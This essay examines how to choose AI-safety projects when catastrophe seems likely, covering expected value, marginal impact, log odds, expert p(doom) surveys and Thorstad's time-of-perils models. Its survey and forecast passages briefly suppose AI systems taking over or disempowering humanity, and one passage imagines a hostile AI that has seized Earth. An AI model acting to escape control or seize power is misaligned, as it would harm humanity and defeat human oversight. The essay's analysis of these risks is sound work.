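# How to choose useful actions when AI catastrophe is the expected outcome

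## What expecting catastrophe means and what must be decided

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence think it will probably lead to human extinction, or to humans permanently losing control of their own future. They still have to choose what to work on. A researcher with one career, or a foundation with one budget, could support technical research on making AI systems safe, a campaign for an international treaty, or courses for newcomers to the field. Each of these projects will probably fail to prevent the catastrophe, and all of them may. Choosing among them draws on decision theory (the study of choice when results are uncertain), the methods conservation biologists use to divide money among species when they expect to lose many of them, and psychological research on how hopelessness affects planning.

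The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman faced this choice in 2026, when he received a Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, and straight afterwards announced that he was moving from mathematical research to AI safety. He moved because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing and was very worried that AI could kill everyone, according to *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). In September he announced an institute to bring other mathematicians to the problem. He readily admits that something like a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. Gowers, who sits on the institute's advisory panel, still defends the work, calculating that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is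 over eight million.

### Expected value and marginal impact

The calculation is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With roughly 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million, lives in expectation. Someone who starts from a 10% risk and reads "0.1%" as a thousandth of that risk would get a reduction of only 0.01 percentage points, or 820,000 lives.

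Either way the figure belongs to mathematicians as a group. One mathematician deciding whether to join them needs the marginal impact, which is the change in the chance or value of an outcome caused by one added project, person or sum of money. For survival it is

P(survival with the project) − P(survival without the project).

The second term is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise. If somebody else would have taken the same post and done it nearly as well, taking it adds only the small difference in how well the two would do the job, plus whatever good the other person now does elsewhere. The newcomer also gives up the chance to do other work. Saving eight million lives in expectation is far better than doing nothing, but a person who could campaign effectively for a treaty has to compare working at the institute with campaigning.

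Suppose a researcher has 80% credence in a hard world, where humanity has a 2% chance of survival, and 20% credence in an easier world, where the chance is 50%. In this two-world example, the overall chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116, or 11.6%, and the chance of catastrophe is 88.4%. If one project would raise the chance of survival to 11.7% and another, at the same cost, would raise it to 11.65%, the researcher should prefer the first, because it adds 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.05. An optimist who starts at 88.4% survival and expects the same gains from each project would rank them in the same order.

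The ranking of actions depends on how much difference each one makes to the outcome, so a high chance of failure does not by itself determine which ones to drop. It can matter indirectly, because the starting chance may affect how much a given effort changes the outcome. For this reason, some researchers measure effort in log odds, a logarithmic scale.

### Three beliefs behind one gloomy sentence

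People in the field use p(doom) to mean a person's overall probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, but they use the term loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The definition can change the estimate several-fold. One researcher recently put AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9% for extinction, so this researcher's p(doom) is either 35% or 9%, depending on the definition.

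A second confusion harms decisions more. Someone who says the world is heading for catastrophe may believe that catastrophe will happen if nobody acts, that it is likely even after everything people will probably do, or that it is certain.

The belief that catastrophe follows if nobody acts is a claim about the default outcome, which is what happens if present trends continue without added effort. It is conditional, like the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superhuman AI. A reader could fully accept that title and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses two conditional estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In the group's worked example, the probability of catastrophe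 is 75% if companies go at full speed through the 18 months between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts, and 40% under a regime of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). To get a p(doom) from these estimates, one also needs a view on which path the world will take.

That step turns a default outcome into an expected one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts for estimates under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. For the risk that AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities, the average probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations.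 (Catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not extinction figures.) Someone who accepts both averages should expect about 17% if they give the mitigations an even chance of happening, and nearly 21% if they give them one chance in ten. The size of the gap between the scenarios is uncertain, since the researchers described the mitigations only briefly and the experts may have imagined different policies.

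If a researcher's p(doom) of 80% accounts for everyone's likely efforts, it already includes a guess about what that researcher will do next year. To choose a project, the researcher has to estimate the chance of survival separately for each option, because the single number doesn't show how the options differ.

If catastrophe were certain whatever anyone did, no project could change the chance of survival, and people would have to choose between projects on other grounds, such as how people live in the meantime. Hardly anyone claims such certainty. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes about as close as a public estimate can, at 99.99% according to Axios, which still leaves one chance in ten thousand. People could also share that estimate but disagree about how much a project could help. One person might hold it because every route to survival looks blocked. Another might hold it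 because one route looks open but nobody seems likely to take it, which gives that person a good reason to work on it.

### How many specialists expect catastrophe

The best recent evidence on whether people in the field expect catastrophe comes from a group inclined to take the risk seriously. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on extinction-level risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, so about a quarter of the group thought catastrophe at least as likely as not. Nine people, or 15%, answered 70% or more.

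Because the question did not mention AI, the answers should if anything overstate p(doom) in the strict sense. One respondent, for example, attributed most of the probability to the downstream effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

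The choice of respondents also affects the results, since people who think the danger is small rarely make a career of it or attend such a summit. One commenter on the results said that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, which the commenter guessed covers about 30% of thinking on AI safety, and had then given them memos by central members of that cluster to read before polling them. An organiser accepted that the group leaned that way but thought that many had answered before reading much. The complaint about the memos bears more on the survey's questions about priorities than on its risk estimates. Another commenter listed schools of thought that the description leaves out, among them academic machine learning, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, and the campaigners of Pause AI. More academics would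 probably have lowered the median, while more people from the institute or the campaign would probably have raised it.

AI researchers in general give much lower numbers. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a large survey, still cited today, of people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the 1,321 answers to its most general question, on the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. About one researcher in twenty answered 70% or higher, compared with about three in twenty at the summit. The researchers' question had no time limit, so the contrast with the summit is a little greater than the raw medians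 suggest.

Critics have attacked that survey as alarmist. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich explains why he declined to take part: some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and he doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis. The first objection does not apply to the question Kauk summarises, which makes no such assumption. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that four differently worded questions got similar answers, with medians of 5% except for one of 10%. The doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, because similar answers to different wordings would show only that the researchers hold a stable opinion, which could still be a guess.

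Wording and audience together can change the answers a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a version of the same question with "unimpeded" added in brackets. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to come, which may explain most of the difference. But "unimpeded" also brings the question closer to asking about the default outcome, and some of the audience may have answered that question instead.

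The 5% is three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Most newer polls of researchers measure something other than p(doom). In a University College London survey of more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests widespread unease, though a person can want a slowdown at a p(doom) of 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, reports that experts and skilled forecasters think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050, though the event they were forecasting falls short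 of extinction.

Individual estimates from late 2026 mostly fall between the two groups' medians or slightly above both. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists older figures still circulating: 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction.

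Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks p(doom) estimates as made-up numbers, and Hinton has called them gut feelings. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade, but then restates the time limit as "by 2030". This easy mistake puts the same risk into less than half the time. The critics are right that a p(doom) summarises someone's judgement and that its exact digits carry little information. Nobody can therefore measure a project's effect by comparing this year's p(doom) with last year's, because a change of 0.1 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from noise. The danger may still be large, though, and people still have to choose what to do.

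On this evidence, only a minority expect catastrophe, even among specialists whose concern brought them to the summit. That minority is not negligible, and some people outside it share its problem. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% also faces a large danger and a list of projects, most of which will make no difference.

### Two ways to choose badly

Paralysis is dropping useful work because success is unlikely. Miscalibrated optimism is choosing work on an inflated chance of success. (Calibration is agreement between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen.)

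Paralysis and unfounded optimism can both be measured by how much they reduce humanity's chance of survival. Suppose a researcher can take up one of two projects. The bold project has a 1% chance of working and would add 2 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if it did, so its expected value is 0.02 points. The modest project has a 50% chance of working and would add 0.1 points, so its expected value is 0.05. A paralysed researcher sees that neither project will change the likely outcome, does neither, and loses the 0.05 points. An optimist inflates the bold project's chance from 1% to 20%, values it at 0.4 points, and chooses it, which loses 0.03 points compared with the modest project. The optimist may never discover the mistake, because a project with a real 20% chance would usually fail too.

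The obvious way to correct either mistake tends to cause the other. Encouraging a despairing researcher may get them back to work, but on a plan that cannot succeed. Telling an optimist the odds frankly may lead them to give up a project that was worth doing.

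## How much one project can change a low chance of survival

A researcher who puts humanity's chance of survival at 2% may suspect that even excellent work will barely change it. Whether this is true depends on how effort affects the probability, and most attempts to work this out use odds.

### Odds, log odds and the logistic curve

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Doubling odds of 1 to 9 gives 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or 18.2%. Doubling the odds from a different starting probability can add many more or far fewer percentage points.

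| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 0.20% | 0.10 |

At very low chances, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the probability, and twice a tiny number is still tiny.

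Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so every doubling of the odds adds the same amount, ln 2 or 0.69, whatever the starting chance. (In base-2 logarithms the amount is exactly one, which is why people also call a doubling one bit.) To get from log odds x back to a probability, one uses the logistic function,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

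whose graph is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Nearly all the movement happens between log odds of −5 and 5, or between chances of 0.7% and 99.3%, as Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, points out.

Suppose humanity starts with a 1% chance of survival and seven projects each double the odds. The first project raises the chance to 1.98%, the second to 3.9% and the third to 7.5%. The seventh raises it from 39% to 56%. Each project adds the same amount in log odds, but the first adds about one percentage point and the seventh adds about 17.

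### Yudkowsky's proposal

In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed measuring work by how much it adds to humanity's log odds of survival. He thought the chance of survival was so low that it would still round to 0% if it doubled. In log odds, that doubling counts for about as much as raising the chance from 50% to 67%. This was part of the measure's appeal, because he wanted a goal that people could still make progress on.

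The measure also helps people with very different estimates of p(doom) discuss the same work. Suppose an optimist who puts the chance of survival at 80% and a pessimist who puts it at 1% both think a new way of detecting deception in AI systems would double the odds of survival. The optimist expects the chance to rise to 88.9%, a gain of nearly nine percentage points, while the pessimist expects a gain of about one point. The gains differ ninefold because the two start from different estimates of survival, even though they agree on how much the technique would improve the odds.

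In a simple model, humanity survives if the quality of its safety research passes some threshold T. That quality is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean m and spread s. The log odds of survival are then (m − T)/s. Work that raises the mean by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, however far away the threshold is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about T should therefore agree on how much the work adds to the log odds.

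Real research may not follow that curve. Howes cautions that people use log odds largely for mathematical convenience, so the scale may not realistically describe how effort reduces risk. With a logistic distribution, a small improvement in research adds about 8% as much probability at a 2% chance of survival as it does at 50%, compared with about 12% as much with a normal distribution.

A more serious problem is that averaging gains in log odds across possible worlds can misrank projects that help in different worlds. In the two-world example, with 80% credence in the hard world and 20% in the easier one, suppose one project would double the odds of survival in the hard world and do nothing in the easier one. It would raise the hard world's chance from 2% to 3.92%, adding 0.8 × 1.92, or about 1.5 percentage points, to the overall chance. A second project would do nothing in the hard world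 but multiply the odds by 1.5 in the easier one, raising the chance there from 50% to 60%. It would add 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, so it is the better choice. Averaging the gains in log odds would wrongly favor the first project by a wide margin, with 0.8 × 0.69, or 0.55, against 0.2 × 0.41, or 0.08, for the second.

The error comes from averaging log odds. A researcher who first calculates the overall chance of survival with each project, 13.1% and 13.6%, will rank the projects correctly. Converting those two figures to log odds doesn't change the ranking, because log odds always rise when probability rises, so the conversion is unnecessary.

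Averaging log odds can even make knowledge look harmful. Before learning which of the two worlds is real, the researcher has an 11.6% chance of survival, or log odds of −2.03. Learning the answer would leave the log odds at −3.89 with 80% probability and at 0 with 20% probability. The average is −3.11, which corresponds to a 4.3% chance. Learning the answer doesn't by itself change humanity's prospects, but a researcher trying to maximize this average would give something up to avoid it.

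Yudkowsky defends log odds as a short-run guide for people who expect more opportunities to multiply the odds later. Over the long run, he too would maximise the probability of survival. His defence is partly right, since an early doubling from 1% is worth far more if other people's work later lifts the chance into the steep part of the curve. But ordinary probabilities can already capture that value. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in ten chance that others will double the odds six times, which would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 39%, and a nine in ten chance that they will achieve nothing. One further doubling then adds 17 points in the first case and about one in the second, or 2.6 points in expectation. Two thirds of that gain comes from the first case. If the researcher believes the first case has a real chance of happening, their overall chance of survival is already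 higher than 1%.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Two people who both put survival at 50% can have good reason to expect very different results from the same effort. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) illustrates this with a campaign for a bill before a city council. If the members are undecided, lobbying might well change the result. If the mayor has already decided and most members will follow, lobbying a few of them will probably change nothing, even though a campaigner who doesn't know the mayor's position may still put the bill's chances at 50%.

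The paper, by the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about whether humanity will reach a very good future if it survives. It also applies its "hidden-difficulty model", whose mathematics Carlo Leonardo Attubato suggested, to survival itself. The model treats the chance of survival, p, as an objective feature of the situation. If history ran many times from the present, with differences too small for anyone to notice, p would be the fraction of runs in which humanity survived. People are uncertain about p because they don't know how hard the problem is.

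In the model, effort moves the log odds by a constant amount per unit. If B stands for the log odds without the added effort, E for the amount of effort and α for how far one unit moves the log odds, then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(B + αE))).

Movability is the gain in probability from one more unit of effort, which is the slope of this curve. Differentiating with respect to E gives

movability = α·p(1 − p).

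The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. When p is 2%, the product is 0.0196, about a thirteenth of its peak.

Someone who is unsure of p has to average movability over the values it might take. Write m for the mean of p. The average of p² equals m² plus the variance of p (the average squared distance from the mean), so

expected movability = α·(average of p − average of p²) = α·[m(1 − m) − variance].

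In the two-world example, m is 0.116, so m(1 − m) is 0.103. The variance is 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.116)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.116)², or 0.037. Subtracting the variance from m(1 − m) leaves 0.066. The researcher should therefore expect about 36% less benefit from a unit of effort than someone who is sure that the chance of survival is exactly 11.6%. If one project raises the log odds by 0.01, it adds 0.066 percentage points to the chance of survival rather than 0.103.

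Averaging the gain across the two worlds directly gives the same answer. The hard world contributes 0.8 × 0.0196, or about 0.016, and the easier world contributes 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. About three quarters of the expected gain therefore comes from the easier world, even though the researcher gives it only a one in five chance.

Someone with 10% credence that survival is certain and 90% that doom is certain has a p(doom) of 90%, close to the 88.4% in the two-world example. Here m(1 − m) and the variance are both 0.09, so the bracket is zero. No effort can help, because the outcome is already fixed in each world. If the chance of survival is instead 99% in the first world and 1% in the second, the bracket rises only to 0.0099, less than a sixth of its value in the two-world example. How much a project could achieve can therefore vary widely even when p(doom) is about 90%.

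For a fixed mean, more uncertainty about p always lowers expected movability. But admitting a chance of an easier world raises the mean as well as the variance, so doubt about a gloomy view can raise expected movability. A researcher who was sure of the hard world would have a bracket of 0.0196, and moving to the two-world beliefs would more than triple it.

Forethought found the correction surprisingly modest. The author's best-guess beliefs about whether humanity will flourish if it survives put most of the weight close to zero and only about 10% on chances between 10% and 95%, yet uncertainty cut expected movability by only about 60%. The author guesses that the cut for survival is smaller, because people have more evidence about survival. For example, near misses with nuclear weapons are evidence against the idea that humanity was always going to be safe. These are one author's subjective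 distributions, and a reader who thinks survival is more nearly predetermined than Forethought does would need a larger cut.

### Unknown leverage and thresholds

The formula cannot show that a project is worth doing without a value for α, which measures how much a unit of effort shifts the log odds. A project with a high α could add more to the chance of survival when that chance is 2% than a project with a low α could when it is 50%. Forethought acknowledges that α varies enormously between problems and may also vary between successive units of effort on the same problem.

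Averaging p(1 − p) and multiplying by a single α also requires leverage to be unrelated to difficulty, which often won't be true. The hard world might be hard because no known technique works there, in which case α is lower there and the easier world matters even more. Or a researcher might have a technique built for severe problems that would be redundant in the easier world. In the two-world example, most of the expected gain comes from the hard world if a unit of effort moves the log odds there more than 3.2 times as far as in the easier one.

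A treaty to limit AI development might achieve little until every major AI power has joined, and a campaign might fail unless it reaches a certain size. If a campaign needs at least 500 people and can never attract more than 50, recruiting the 50th adds nothing. But when nobody knows how many people are needed, each recruit has some chance of being the one who brings the campaign to that number. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, each of the first 1,000 recruits has a 0.1% chance of making the difference. A recruit who almost certainly changes nothing can therefore still have a worthwhile expected effect, as a voter can in a close election.

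### The chance of averting catastrophe, and of causing it

Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that when you decide whether to work on AI safety, what counts is the probability that you avert a catastrophe, rather than how likely the catastrophe is. Some people worry that this work resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone to hand over their money by promising an enormous benefit that will almost certainly never arrive. A common reply is that p(doom) is high, so the danger isn't far-fetched. Thornley responds with an example in which God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. Hell has a 50% chance, but you should keep your wallet because the chance that giving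 it away affects the toss is minuscule.

Thornley still thinks AI safety passes this test, because almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That makes influence possible, but not necessarily likely. If each of four people in a chain has a 10% chance of passing an argument on persuasively, it gets through once in 10,000 attempts. At 1% each, it gets through once in 100 million, and the president would still have to act on it. A chance of one in 10,000, or one in a million, is not absurdly small by everyday standards, since airlines train every pilot for engine failures that most will never face.

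Two replies to Thornley's post limit where its argument applies. The first is that people often cite a high p(doom) when arguing about what governments should do. Governments could plausibly reduce the risk a great deal, so for them a high p(doom) provides most of the case for action, and Thornley agreed. The second is that if many people each refuse to act because their own contribution is tiny, they may together miss a large reduction in risk that they could have achieved with a modest sacrifice. This is a good argument for recruiting and funding a whole group, but a person deciding whether to join still needs to know how much they would add, which depends on how many others are already there.

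Thornley accepts that the calculation must also include the chance of making things worse. If a project has one chance in 10,000 of averting catastrophe and 0.8 chances in 10,000 of causing one, its net effect is only 0.2 in 10,000. Raising the estimate of harm by half would make the project worse than doing nothing. Commenters pressed this objection on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a first-year university student's attempt to value one added career. One argued that even useless work does harm, because it distracts people from better work. Another believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested including this risk by assuming a 90% chance that doubling the field's staff cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected cut is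 then 8%, not much less than the 10% if the work were certain to help, but it would be zero if helping and harming were equally likely.

### The average researcher and the next one

Some published estimates of a researcher's effect divide the whole field's impact by the number of people in it. This gives the average impact, but a newcomer needs to know the marginal impact, meaning the difference one more person would make. That is usually smaller, because people already in the field have taken up many of the most promising problems and each new person competes for the same experienced supervisors.

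*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* offers both kinds of estimate. A microdoom is one millionth of a probability of existential catastrophe, so averting one saves about 8,000 people alive today in expectation. One of its models has a field of 350 people cutting the risk by 10 percentage points between them, which comes to 0.10/350, or 286 microdooms each on average. Another has returns that grow with the logarithm of the field's size, reaching a 20-point cut at an ideal size of 100,000. The 351st person then adds

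0.20 × (ln 351 − ln 350)/ln 100,000,

or about 49 microdooms. By the same formula, the first 350 people have already cut the risk by about 10 points, almost exactly what the averaging model assumes. So the nearly sixfold gap between 286 and 49 comes from the difference between average and marginal impact. The marginal figure also falls as the field grows. With 1,100 people, the count the student used in 2026, the formula gives the next one about 16 microdooms.

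Researchers also differ widely in impact, which the average doesn't show. In the 286-microdoom model, a tenth of the researchers account for 90% of the impact, so the median researcher averts only 31 microdooms, and even one at the 90th percentile averts fewer than the mean. Newcomers who can't tell where they will end up should still use the mean for newcomers, since it includes the small chance of being exceptional, and revise their estimate as they learn how good they are.

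*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* also uses the average impact per researcher. Its middle estimate assumes that 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of reducing extinction risk by 5%, treated as five percentage points, or 10 microdooms each. If returns diminished as in the logarithmic model, the next researcher would add about an eighth as much. The low estimate assumes 10,000 researchers and a 1% chance of a 1% reduction, or 0.01 microdooms each.

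An older method by Owen Cotton-Barratt, from *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, comes closer to measuring marginal impact. It multiplies the total risk by the share of bad outcomes that doubling the research community would avert, then divides by the community's size when risky systems arrive. With a 20% risk, a 5% share and 2,000 researchers, each added person averts 0.20 × 0.05/2,000, or 5 microdooms. This is an average over everyone who joins during the doubling, so it understates the first person's impact by about 30% if returns are logarithmic. That error is trivial because the method's creators expected it to be right only within a few orders of magnitude.

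In 2026 the student tried to estimate the value of a single early-career researcher. The student assumed that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort cuts the remaining risk by 5%, a figure that nobody has measured. In the estimate, a graduate with 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives contributes about 1.7 years of full-strength research to a total of 15,000. The student counted only 30% of that contribution, because someone else might have filled the post. To support the 30%, the student noted that applications to a large training programme are growing faster than the number of working researchers, but this could equally mean that more people are ready to take any given post.

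*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.75%, citing the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Multiplying the paper's inputs gives roughly 0.02 microdooms (one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe) at 0.75% risk and 0.6 at 25%. The student who wrote the paper left the text unchanged, warned that other numbers might be wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

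Scaling the result with p(doom) also assumes that doubling total effort removes the same share of the remaining risk in every world. If that share is 5%, doubling effort raises survival from 50% to 52.5% in the easier world of the two-world example, and from 2% to 6.9% in the hard one. The odds of survival rise by about a tenth in the easier world and more than triple in the hard one. This is a strong assumption, since few people who believe in the hard world think research is so much more effective there. A pessimist who enters a high p(doom) in such a calculator will therefore get too high an estimate of the effect, and would do better to estimate it separately in each world.

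These estimates run from 0.01 microdooms per researcher to 49 for the next researcher and 286 for the average researcher. Without the averages, they still range from 0.02 to 49, a factor of more than 2,000. By comparison, the correction for uncertainty about p in the two-world example was about a third. A researcher choosing between two projects will usually learn more by asking how each would change what a laboratory or a government does than by refining their p(doom).

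## What a reduction in one risk is worth when other risks remain

If humanity survives the development of advanced AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war could still wipe it out later, so the value of averting an AI catastrophe depends partly on the risks that remain. Two results seem to have opposite implications for a pessimist. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high risk tends to make risk reduction less valuable. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) show that, other things being equal, more of the money should go to the danger humanity is least likely to survive.

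### When every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad starts from a simple model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. If humanity survives this century, it collects v for this century, v for the next with probability 1 − r, and so on:

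v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

If humanity survives each century with probability 1 − r, and each century it survives has value v, the expected value of the world today is (1 − r)·v/r. That equals the value of four centuries of human life if r is 20%, and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%.

Suppose a project lowers this century's risk but not later risks. An absolute cut subtracts a fixed amount δ from r. It adds δ to the chance of a future worth v/r, so it is worth δ·v/r. A relative cut removes a fraction f of the risk, so δ = f·r and the cut is worth f·v, whatever r is.

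Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. The first cut removes ten times as many percentage points, but the future it protects is a tenth as long. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is therefore worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting 0.1 points is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it starts at 20%.

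More generous assumptions raise these values, but the values remain low when risk is high. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, a 10% relative cut in risk is worth 50 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only half the value of the present century when it is 20%. Even a project that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five ninths of the present century's value at a risk of 20%.

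*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same reasoning to one danger among several. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. In one of their models, each year of human life saved cost $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculated this cost assuming that humanity also faces other dangers. It hardly changes if the total extinction risk is 1% per century, but if the total is 20%, it rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities.

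These results count against the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. They don't show that reducing the risk has little value, since v is the value of a century of life for the whole human population. They also do little to weaken arguments based on people alive today, such as the one that uses Gowers's figure of eight million lives.

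### The time of perils

The usual reply is that risk will not stay high. On this view humanity is living through a "time of perils", and if it survives, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad models this as N centuries at risk r, followed by a lower risk r′ in every later century. A relative cut f in this century's risk is then worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v(1 − r′)/r′.

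The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds f·v. The rest is the value of reaching safety. It multiplies the percentage points removed this century, f·r, by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. With r at 20%, a 10% relative cut is worth the following number of centuries of human life:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
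|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

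Thorstad doubts that humanity's danger is like the weekend. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more destructive still. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting risk to fall anyway:

- Humanity may grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop of several orders of magnitude. Even uniting all nations would make the largest ones care about at most twenty times as many people as they do now.
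- Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues with an economic model. In the model consumption drives the risk, whereas most pessimists blame technology. The result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have little incentive to do when other countries share the benefit.
- People may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, against one in six for existential risk overall. A hostile AI that had taken control of Earth would hardly be stopped by a colony on Mars.

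The 2022 paper called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The later version finds only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. It also leaves out the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period.

EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes a version of that argument from the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects extinction risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Two of his seven reasons are that AI systems which share human goals would block threats from those that don't, and that AI could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

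AI also fits the time of perils better than nuclear weapons do. Nuclear arsenals are dangerous for as long as they exist, whereas much of the danger from AI lies in a single transition, when people first build systems they could not stop. If this transition takes up the whole dangerous period, N is 1, and the formula above reduces to f·r·v/r′. An absolute cut is then worth δ·v/r′. This value does not depend on the current risk, so a pessimist and an optimist who agree about the later risk should value each percentage point of reduction equally.

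Not knowing when the transition will come can make a one-off danger look permanent. Suppose the transition has a 10% chance of happening in each century, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving it. Until it happens, a forecaster would correctly put the extinction risk at 5% per century. Someone who mistook this for a constant risk would conclude that humanity is bound to die out eventually, when it has a 50% chance of surviving the transition.

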